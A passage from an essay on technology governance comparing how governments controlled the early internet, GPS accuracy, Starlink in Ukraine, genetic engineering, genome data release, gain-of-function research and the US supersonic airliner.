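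By then the main American research network was NSFNET, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) had started in the mid-1980s. Its acceptable-use policy allowed only traffic that supported research and education on the backbone, the long-distance lines that joined the regional networks. This was a restriction on business rather than a safety measure, and it encouraged companies to build long-distance networks of their own. Meanwhile, the NSF told its regional networks to find commercial customers to lower costs for everyone. Congress relaxed the restriction in 1992.

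### Security left for later

The designers had early warning that the network was easy to break into. Metcalfe (1973), in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (RFC 602), pointed out that people chose passwords such as their initials, and that anyone with the right telephone number could dial in without identifying themselves. Two major computers had recently crashed in suspicious circumstances, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password of a third.

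Metcalfe's warning was public from the start, unlike the memos about the Space Shuttle's booster joints, but it had little effect. In 1980 ARPA was still paying BBN to study a login for the dial-in points, after an earlier attempt had run into problems. In March 1981 Haughney conceded that for the time being he could only ask users not to share the phone numbers. When the Morris worm spread in 1988, one of its methods was guessing weak passwords.

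TCP/IP also had no encryption, so anyone who could tap a line could read the traffic, and it had no way to check who had sent it. According to Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, Cerf began working with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a secure internet in 1975, but the only suitable equipment was classified. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. British intelligence had already invented it in secret. Cerf regarded the 1976 paper as speculative mathematics, and said that no practical, unclassified method was available when he and his colleagues fixed the design in 1978.

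He explains why the NSA's equipment could not go into an open network but leaves out other options. Three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical public-key method, in 1977, the same year the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher for unclassified data. DES needs both ends to hold the same secret key, and distributing keys across a network of independent institutions would have been hard. Still, the Pentagon did not enforce TCP/IP until 1983, which left five years to add encryption, at least as an option.

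Cerf gave different reasons in the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*. After five years of design work, he wanted to get the network built and tested, and stopping to add public-key encryption would not have helped. He also doubted that the students who made up most of the early users would have looked after their keys, and thought a network that was harder to use might not have caught on. He called security "retrofittable", and engineers did later add encryption to websites. But the newspaper pointed out that some traffic was still unencrypted decades later, and that identifying users remained a serious problem.

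Classification seems to have removed the easiest route to a secure internet, while haste and convenience explain much of the remaining insecurity. Encryption would not have stopped the Morris worm, which exploited faults in the software on each computer. The military paid more attention to security once it depended on the technology. A letter accompanying one of the Defense Science Board's reports on the new defence network urged the Pentagon to set up a group to oversee security problems.

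### Handing over the backbone

In April 1995 the NSF stopped paying for the NSFNET backbone. Commercial carriers took over the long-distance traffic and exchanged it at connection points run by telephone companies. The government had planned this for years and was not reacting to any harm. Private networks had already grown large enough to carry the traffic.

After the handover, the government could no longer decide who could connect, what they could send or which protocol they had to use. It kept its ordinary legal powers over companies and cables, and until 2016 it supervised the internet's central list of names and addresses under a Commerce Department contract. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body open to anyone, already set the technical standards. According to Vermeer, the group refused an American request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier,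 arguing that the change would weaken security.

Cerf's design allowed for 4.3 billion addresses, which turned out to be too few, so engineers began designing a replacement, IPv6, in the mid-1990s. Nobody could set a deadline and switch off the old version. IPv6 launched officially in 2012, but only a little over a quarter of Google's users had it when Cerf spoke to the South China Morning Post several years later. The far larger number of machines would have slowed any conversion, but the 1983 switch also had a deadline backed by a penalty.

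Vermeer takes no position on whether the government should have kept more control. He suggests that a different design for the system that translates website names into addresses might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments. He also notes complaints that mergers among internet providers have made the internet less competitive.

### Private networks and Minitel

IBM introduced a networking system, Systems Network Architecture (SNA), in 1974. IBM controlled its development, and it worked best between IBM machines. A central mainframe set up each connection, which made SNA easier to secure. By 1978 IBM's engineers had worked out how to encrypt SNA connections with DES, using keys distributed by the mainframe. The internet had no central machine that everyone trusted to distribute keys. Still, IBM's privately owned systems were vulnerable too. In December 1987 a Christmas greeting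 that mailed itself to everyone in a user's address files spread from a German university through academic networks and clogged IBM's internal network. The Morris worm spread across the internet eleven months later.

CompuServe and America Online sold millions of people access to services that the companies controlled. A single operator was much easier to steer than the internet. In December 1995, after an investigation by German prosecutors, CompuServe blocked about 200 sex-related discussion groups for its customers worldwide, but the groups remained available through other internet providers.

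France's state telephone administration launched Minitel in the early 1980s and supplied free terminals to many homes. Haddad reports that millions of people could use it for banking, shopping and train tickets before 1990. Private companies supplied most of the services, but the administration connected them, collected the charges and could cut them off. The terminals were little more than a screen and a keyboard, so there was almost nothing for a worm to infect. Minitel was publicly funded and fairly secure, and the state could steer it until it closed in 2012, but outsiders could not extend it as they could the internet.

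### Funding or research culture

Klee Dienes, the software founder whom Haddad interviewed, argues that the internet became open because governments want common standards while investors want to keep competitors out. The example of Xerox supports the part about investors. Metcalfe came from the same circle of researchers as Cerf, where open research was the norm, but his work at Xerox became company property.

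France is a harder case for Dienes, because the state paid for both open and centrally managed networks. CYCLADES, at a government research institute, openly shared the designs that Cerf drew on. The telephone administration preferred a network that it could manage centrally, and in the late 1970s the government cut the funding for CYCLADES. Public money was therefore not enough to make a network open. It also mattered which part of the state spent the money and whether it had a network business to protect, as the telephone administration did and ARPA did not.

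The research culture also depended on the funder's support. In the early 1970s BBN refused to give other ARPANET researchers the source code for its switches, and ARPA had to tell the company it had no right to withhold the code. The agency later paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build TCP/IP into its version of the Unix operating system, which universities could obtain cheaply. That version came out in 1983, the year ARPANET changed over to TCP/IP, and gave many computer science departments a working copy of the protocols years before OSI was ready.

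## GPS

GPS is the clearest case of a state changing the purpose of a technology it owned. The US Defense Department approved the system in 1973 and spent around $10 billion developing it over two decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. For most of the 1990s, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. President Bill Clinton ended that practice in 2000, and in 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites without that capability. GPS remained government-owned throughout, unlike the internet's backbone.

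### How the owner could blur a position

At least 24 satellites circle the Earth at a height of about 20,000 kilometres. Each one continuously broadcasts the time on its atomic clock and a description of its orbit. A receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix its position if its clock were perfect, but receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. Because the clock error is the same for every satellite, the receiver can use a fourth satellite to solve for it along with its three coordinates.

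The fourth satellite cannot correct for satellite clocks that are each wrong by a different amount. Selective Availability, the Pentagon's method of degrading the civilian signal, made the clocks wander in this way. A clock error of a third of a millionth of a second shifts the measured distance by 100 metres. The operators could also broadcast slightly false orbital data. Military receivers had encryption keys that let them remove both errors.

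The Pentagon introduced the feature because the civilian signal proved too accurate. Designers had expected accuracy of 100 metres for civilians and 10 metres for the military, but tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller gap, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In the late 1970s a report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon chose 500 metres, then relaxed the limit to 100 in June 1983.

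In March 1990, the U.S. military turned on Selective Availability, which blurred the civilian GPS signal to deny enemies its full accuracy. It turned the feature off that September, as American troops gathered for the Gulf War, the first large war in which the United States used GPS. The forces had too few military receivers, and many soldiers carried civilian ones. The feature worked only on the whole world at once, so blurring the signal over Iraq would have handicapped those soldiers too.

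### The civilian commitment

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed off course between Alaska and Seoul, killing all 269 people aboard. Two weeks later the White House (1983) announced that the United States was prepared to let civilian aircraft use GPS once the system became operational, which was expected in 1988. In many histories, this announcement is the moment when a military system opened to the public.

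Weeden (2025), an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space, found little support for that story. In April 1973 the deputy defense secretary had asked the programme's planners to consider civilian needs, and in 1981 the Pentagon had announced a policy of civilian access. Apart from the press statement, Weeden found no record of a directive that changed the programme after the shooting. But former officials recalled that colleagues kept citing the statement in later disputes as the basic promise to civilians. Because a president had made the commitment in public, it was hard for the Pentagon to withdraw it.

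The full service was five years late, partly because of the loss of *Challenger*. The Air Force had booked the first operational satellite on a Shuttle flight in January 1987, then moved it to an expendable rocket, which flew in February 1989. The government declared GPS operational for civilians in December 1993.

### How the degradation leaked

By then, civilians had found a way around Selective Availability, called differential GPS. Engineers place a receiver at a spot whose exact position they know. It compares the signals it receives with those it should receive, and a transmitter broadcasts the difference as a correction. Nearby receivers have almost the same errors from the same satellites, so they can use the correction to remove both the Pentagon's deliberate error and natural ones, such as delays in the upper atmosphere. According to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*,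 which US officials prepared in 2000, the method gave positions accurate to between 1 and 7 metres.

Some of the correction services belonged to the same government. The Coast Guard was building one for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing the Wide Area Augmentation System to send corrections to aircraft from satellites. Weeden notes that one federal agency was in effect running a programme to undo another's. The Pentagon considered the FAA's system a threat to national security, but the FAA wanted accurate positions to make flying safer and more efficient.

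The National Research Council pointed out in 1995 that both services would be more accurate than GPS without the deliberate error, and that Russia's satellite system already matched undegraded GPS. It recommended switching Selective Availability off immediately and giving up the ability to use it after three years. Although the Pentagon owned every satellite and controlled every clock, within a few years it could deny accuracy only to people without the extra equipment, which an enemy with some money and planning would have had.

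### Giving up the power

Congress ordered an independent study of the future management of GPS and made the Pentagon pay for it. A provision in Congress's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* then barred the defense secretary from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless he submitted a plan that included other ways of denying GPS to hostile forces.

About a month before that deadline, Clinton approved a compromise, set out in the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996). The government intended to end the degradation within ten years, which gave the military time to prepare. From 2000, the president would decide each year whether to continue the degradation. The Defense and Transportation departments would jointly chair a board to manage GPS, and civilians would pay no direct fees.

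Clinton ended the degradation in the first year of those reviews, on the defense secretary's recommendation. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he said that the change would have minimal impact on national security and that the military had shown it could block GPS in a single region. Civilians could already get around the degradation, and regional blocking gave the Pentagon a more precise replacement. Competition may also have mattered, because the European Union had started its own system, Galileo, in 1999, and a degraded American signal gave it a good reason to continue.

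The operators removed the error from all the satellites just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. The government had predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20, and existing receivers needed no modification. On one receiver that engineers monitored for the Air Force, the position error fell to 2.8 metres in the first few hours, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*.

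Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the joint board announced that the policy had not changed, and it gave a similar assurance in March 2003 as the Iraq war began. But a future president could still have reversed the policy. Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007) describes a July meeting of the government's GPS advisory board at which the president of OnStar, a vehicle navigation and emergency service, argued that his 2 million users needed assurance of a stable signal. That September the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the ability to degrade signals.

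This did steer the technology, but toward openness, and it became hard to undo. Europe had earlier asked about joining GPS or building an international system, perhaps with shared ownership like that of the communications satellite body Intelsat, but Washington blocked both. Europe then built its own system, Galileo. Phones now combine American, European, Russian and Chinese signals, so if Washington degraded GPS today, it would mostly push users to rival systems.

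### One weak signal

While officials argued about the accuracy of GPS, they paid less attention to the risks of depending on it. Its signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a small nearby transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that a receiver calculates a false position (spoofing). In 1996 the FAA nevertheless planned to phase out every other air navigation aid by 2010.

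A presidential commission questioned that plan, and in 1998 the White House ordered a study. The Volpe Center, a research centre in the Transportation Department, published the resulting report, *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System*, in 2001. Its engineers concluded that GPS could not be the only source of position or timing for some critical uses, and that backups were necessary wherever a failure could threaten lives or cause major economic damage. They noted that power grids and telephone networks used GPS clocks in ways that were not obvious. They also wanted the government to keep modernising Loran-C, a ground-based radio system with a far stronger signal, until deciding whether to use it as a backup.

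The department published the report on 10 September 2001. Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS?* (2001) reported that government security concerns had delayed the report's release for many months, while an earlier FAA-funded study that supported relying on GPS alone had come out quickly. In March 2002 the transportation secretary accepted all of Volpe's recommendations.

The FAA delayed closing its ground-based navigation aids, and airliners can still navigate without GPS. But the government switched off Loran-C in 2010 without a national backup for GPS. In 2018 Congress told the Transportation Department to set up a land-based source of precise time within two years, but did not fund it. The department published tests of commercial alternatives in 2021, and in 2025 the Federal Communications Commission was still asking the public how to encourage them.

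Meanwhile the threat grew, and in 2024 OpsGroup, an association of people who work in international flight operations, found that spoofing was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia. Most of this was a side effect of armed conflict, but truck drivers have also used jammers to hide from their employers. According to Weeden, GPS's civilian signals still had no protection against spoofing in September 2025.

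Weeden traces part of the neglect to the military's interests. The Pentagon wanted to be able to jam civilian signals in a war zone, so it had little reason to make them harder to jam. Export controls also restrict sales of receivers that resist interference. The Pentagon controlled the budget but did not think it should pay for features that only civilians needed. Civilian users had no comparable budget, and because they were not paying for GPS, they had no business to take elsewhere. In 2001 officials expected a stronger civilian signal for aviation to be fully operational by 2014, but it was still incomplete in 2025. By then civilian users had a lot to lose. Haddad cites an estimate that GPS had brought the US private sector $1.4 trillion in benefits by 2017, about 90% of it after 2010.

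### Starlink over Ukraine

The nearest private counterpart to GPS is Starlink, the satellite internet network that SpaceX owns and Ukraine's army depends on. GPS satellites broadcast to anyone with a receiver, so the operator cannot cut off an individual user. Starlink exchanges data with each terminal separately, so SpaceX can refuse service based on location, customer or speed.

Three people told Reuters that in September 2022 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage near Beryslav in southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* relays their account. Brovko, summarising the same investigation for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, writes that engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted a plan to encircle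 Russian troops. Musk reportedly feared nuclear escalation. SpaceX disputed the report. If the sources are right, Musk made a decision about a foreign war that no board, court or legislature reviewed, and the public learned of it almost three years later.

Musk may have acted out of caution, since a wider war was a serious danger in 2022. But he was not an elected official, and Ukraine could not appeal his decision.

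Four years later the US government appeared to do much the same thing, no more openly. Starshield is a military version of Starlink that SpaceX licenses to the government. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian soldiers reported restrictions on it, and drones stopped in mid-flight. h.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону відмовився розслідувати перебої Starlink і Starshield в Україні* (2026) describes connections failing above 160 km/h, a speed that interceptors need to catch fast Russian drones. Musk said that the government owned and controlled Starshield and that any limits were ultimately up to the president, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026). Anonymous White House officials denied any involvement.

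Reuters then reported that the order had come from inside the White House. Its sources did not say who gave it, and one senior official told the agency that it was not the president, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 15 October that service was back, but the limits evidently persisted or returned. On 23 October Donald Trump said that Musk had lifted them, but defence officials contradicted him. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, reported normal speeds the next day.

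So state control did not by itself make the decision accountable. Ending Selective Availability was an easier decision to make in public, because it gave people something in peacetime, whereas the Starshield limits hurt a country at war. But the GPS policy also had a published text, a yearly presidential review, a board that included civilian departments, and a statute that put the burden of justification on the Pentagon. In 2026 legislators could only ask questions about the Starshield limits. DeLauro and McCollum (2026), senior Democrats on the House committee that controls federal spending, asked the defense secretary who had authorised the restrictions and under what authority. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. According to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026), the inspector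 general's office declined on 27 October, calling it a contractual matter, and referred the senators to the Air Force.

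## Genetic engineering and the human genome

The US government could change the purpose of GPS because it owned the satellites. In biology it mostly pays scientists who work for someone else, and it controls their work through grant conditions, which affect only people who want the money.

### The pause and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 a committee he chaired for the National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to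 bacteria that did not naturally carry them, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA.

The letter had no legal force, and some scientists thought it overcautious. According to Vermeer, Berg later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories observed the pause. Berg was not a neutral witness, but the claim is plausible because few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another.

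About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to lift the pause. Most were scientists, but the organisers also invited lawyers, journalists and officials. The Soviet Union, which was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, sent five delegates. The organisers kept weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. The meeting agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that rose with the estimated risk. These included sealed rooms, filtered air and weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

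### Conditions on the grant

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, banned a few experiments and limited most cultures to ten litres. They applied to NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). An interagency committee then persuaded the other federal agencies to require the researchers they funded to follow the guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

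NIH now both paid for the research and policed it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH director Donald Fredrickson judged it most urgent to let the research proceed, and issued the guidelines before completing the environmental impact statement. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, enlarged the agency's advisory committee and gave about a third of the seats to people chosen for their knowledge of fields such as law, ethics and public health.

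Early enforcement relied on scientists' honesty. In March 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, realised that it had cloned the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that NIH had approved only provisionally. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach that autumn from the journal *Science*. NIH was tougher on Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his department.

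### Private firms and the city of Cambridge

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In March 1977 the interagency committee recommended a law to cover everyone, and members of Congress introduced several bills. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. In 1980 NIH instead added a procedure under which companies could submit their projects voluntarily and keep their trade secrets.

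Companies seem to have cooperated. Eli Lilly, which planned to sell human insulin made by bacteria, asked NIH for permission to grow more than ten litres of the bacteria, although the law did not require it to. Lilly needed the Food and Drug Administration to approve the insulin, and it did not want to revive the bills in Congress. But no federal inspector checked whether companies followed the guidelines, so the evidence of compliance comes largely from the companies themselves.

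The race to make that insulin shows how much the rules could matter. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to use DNA copied from human cells, which required the highest level of containment under the guidelines. In September 1978 the team flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to do this, and later discovered that it had cloned the rat gene by mistake. Meanwhile, Genentech, a private company founded in 1976, had worked with a California hospital to build the human gene from chemicals. The guidelines were much less strict about synthetic genes, so Genentech probably owed its freedom more to its method than to its private funding.

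Cambridge, Massachusetts, extended the NIH guidelines to privately funded research. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings and the city council asked for a moratorium. The city appointed a review board of residents without expertise in the field, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the research proceed with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council made the guidelines, with those additions, compulsory for anyone doing the research in the city. The ordinance does not seem to have deterred companies, as Biogen moved in a few years later and Cambridge became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

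### Loosening the rules

Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. NIH also tested the danger directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave them to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed no special approval.

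NIH could relax its rules quickly because they were conditions of funding. Had Congress passed one of the 1977 bills, scientists would have needed another act to remove restrictions that the evidence no longer supported. But the same flexibility would have let NIH drop a precaution that was still needed, and critics at the time suspected it was doing so.

### Releasing the genome every night

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, set out to read the entire sequence of human DNA by 2005. NIH and the US Department of Energy paid for the American part. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for much of the rest, so the money was not all public. Governments in Germany, France, Japan and later China funded smaller shares.

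James Watson, who led NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, promised in 1988 to spend some of the budget on studying the work's ethical, legal and social implications. The share started at about 3%, and in 1993 Congress required NIH's genome centre to spend at least 5%. The research contributed to a 2008 law that bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds. The funding was probably the most anyone had spent on bioethics, but its recipients could not block or delay the sequencing.

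The project's rule on openness had more force. While mapping the DNA of a tiny worm, John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States had shared their results every night, which exposed errors and kept laboratories from duplicating work. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, they persuaded the project's leaders to do the same with human DNA. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the history of the resulting Bermuda Principles. Laboratories were to post any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters on the internet, preferably within 24 hours, and no one was to get privileged access. The previous rule had allowed six months.

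Several scientists objected to the 24-hour rule for releasing data. Maynard Olson, who favoured open data, boycotted the meeting and argued that a laboratory needed more than a day to learn whether its machines were working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams thought the rule unsuitable for smaller centres. In practice the 24-hour limit was a target, and in 1997 some centres were still releasing data only every three months.

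The Wellcome Trust and NIH both made rapid release of sequence data a condition of their grants in 1996. NIH could not simply forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal money. NIH instead announced that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it would monitor its grantees. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that grantees seem to have avoided such patents.

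Germany's research ministry had promised a group of drug companies three months' privileged access to its scientists' data. In March 1997 the American funders warned the ministry that, with this policy, Germany was in effect not taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks. The ministry had exempted the sequencing laboratories by 1998, and later could not trace any patents to the arrangement.

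NIH had not always favoured openness. In 1991 it applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments that Venter and Adams had found while working there. Watson opposed the applications and resigned after a quarrel with NIH's director, Bernadine Healy. Her successor, Harold Varmus, dropped the applications in 1994. The same year, the drug company Merck paid for Waterston's laboratory to publish gene fragments within 48 hours. Like ARPA's researchers, Merck had a practical reason for openness, since it feared that other companies' patents would obstruct its own research.

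### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Venter announced a new company, later named Celera, that would sequence the whole genome within three years. He planned to sell access to a database and release data every three months. When the public project's leaders complained, he replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", as quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

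The public project asked for more money and moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003. It also postponed its aim of a near-perfect sequence and rushed out a rough draft to put most of the genome in the public domain before Celera could sell it. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the public project continued and declared its version complete in April 2003. Many observers credit Celera with speeding up the public project, although faster sequencing machines reached both sides at about the same time. Celera also used the public data to assemble its own draft, so it did not show what a private effort could have done alone.

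In 1998 some Department of Energy officials considered working with Celera, the public genome project's private competitor, but the plan collapsed after the Wellcome Trust found out.

This comparison is better matched than those involving bombs or spacecraft, because two teams sequenced the same genome in the same years with similar methods. But it tests openness much more than caution, because the sequence itself was not dangerous to handle.

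### What Celera's licences did to research

From 2001 anyone could look up Celera's draft, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But Celera barred users from redistributing the data and required commercial users to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access. They knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003, after which the restrictions would no longer matter.

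The economist Heidi Williams used that short window to measure the effects of the restrictions. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* the following year, tracked 27,882 genes. Celera had controlled 1,682 of them for a time. Williams counted the scientific papers linking each gene to a disease or other trait, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test that used it. By 2009 Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others.

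Those gaps could overstate the effect, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early and may have left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, which reduced the estimated effect to between 20% and 30%.

She also compared each gene with itself over time, which controls for any fixed trait, including how promising the gene was. Publications on a Celera gene rose in the first year after the gene entered the public domain and stayed higher, with no sign of a brief rush of papers that researchers had been holding back.

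Finally, she looked only at Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which the project sequenced it. The later group caught up in the number of new papers per year, but less was known about what those genes did for the rest of the period. Her results are consistent with the extra year of restrictions causing the loss of a year of research that was never made up.

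Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company brought the whole sequence forward by a year or two, that gain might outweigh the loss on 6% of the genes. She suggests that a government could have kept the gain and avoided the loss by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data. Her study measures the effect of restrictive licences, which a public body could also impose, as NIH's patent applications had shown.

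### Paying for dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research alters a germ to give it new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn which natural strains pose a threat. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, reported making versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous and asked others doing such work to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty existing projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them resume.

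The pause on funding some gain-of-function research lasted until December 2017, when a new framework required a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services to review the riskiest proposals before they were funded. The panel reviewed only proposals that NIH referred to it, and it received only a handful in its first few years. As with the early recombinant DNA rules, the agency that wanted the research done decided which projects needed scrutiny.

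EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, used part of an NIH grant for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH decided that the experiments fell outside the pause, on condition that EcoHealth report at once if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not reported such a result promptly. The viruses in the experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, and the origin of the pandemic remains disputed. But the case showed how little a funder may know about work it supports through an intermediary in a foreign laboratory. The government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January 2025.

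In May 2024 the White House science office published a policy that extended review to more pathogens and made institutions responsible for identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered the office to replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Government scientists helped reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. Work that might fall under the ban goes to a single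 review body outside the funding agency, which addresses an old weakness. The body must name its members and report its recommendations every year.

The policy also increases the government's leverage over the institutions it funds. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Applicants must certify that they comply, and the policy treats that certification as material to payment, so a false one could expose them to a lawsuit for defrauding the government.

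Scientists' main complaint is that the policy is vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could be either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology said the bans would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

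One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the guidance is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review procedures are in place.

### Work without federal money

Trump's 2025 order also gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy for dangerous research done without federal funding. The new policy, issued eight months after that deadline, left the matter to a working group. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would take further legislation.

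The policy also covers some privately funded work. A university that takes any federal money for the life sciences must identify risky projects funded by others and report them every year. A company or foundation laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent checks, and warned that not doing so might count against it if it ever applies for federal funding. Separate regulations cover anyone who holds certain listed pathogens, regardless of funding, but altering a germ that is not on the list can also make it dangerous.

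NIH is replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its August 2026 draft would extend their scope from recombinant DNA to nearly all research on known or potential biological hazards. NIH would still apply the guidelines only as a condition of its awards, as it did in 1976 (NIH, 2026).

A dispute in Boston shows the kind of research these rules may not cover. In October 2022 Boston University researchers reported that they had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, compared with 100% for the original strain. An NIH official complained that she had learned of the experiment from the news. The university answered that it had paid for the work itself and did not need federal clearance. It did have approval from the Boston Public Health Commission, which regulates such laboratories in the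 city regardless of who funds them.

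## Supersonic airliners and other cancelled programmes

A government that pays for a technology can also stop paying. In March 1971, Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner after nearly a billion dollars had been spent on it. Britain, which was building the rival Concorde with France, spent ten years looking for a way to withdraw but never did. The two aircraft were meant for the same passengers and faced the same objections, so comparing them can show what allows a government to use its power to stop paying.

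### An airliner that missed its targets

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. The following June, soon after Pan American took options on six Concordes, President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a larger and faster aircraft. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates his proposal used, had found "no economic justification" for the aircraft. Kennedy told Congress that the main dangers were technical failure, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not accept. He wanted the schedule to include points at which the government could redirect or end the work.

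A sonic boom is the shock wave that trails an aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound. People hear it as a bang in a strip tens of miles wide under the whole supersonic route. Kennedy's proposal limited the extra air pressure from the boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot in cruising flight, and compared 2.5 pounds to nearby thunder. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the programme, subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day, averaging 1.3 pounds, for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms.

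Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, then found the swing mechanism too heavy. The FAA accepted a new design weighing 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's limit. Its sonic boom was expected to reach 2 pounds per square foot in cruising flight and 3.5 during acceleration. One official told the *New York Times* that the administration was "all-out for economics now and to hell with the sonic boom".

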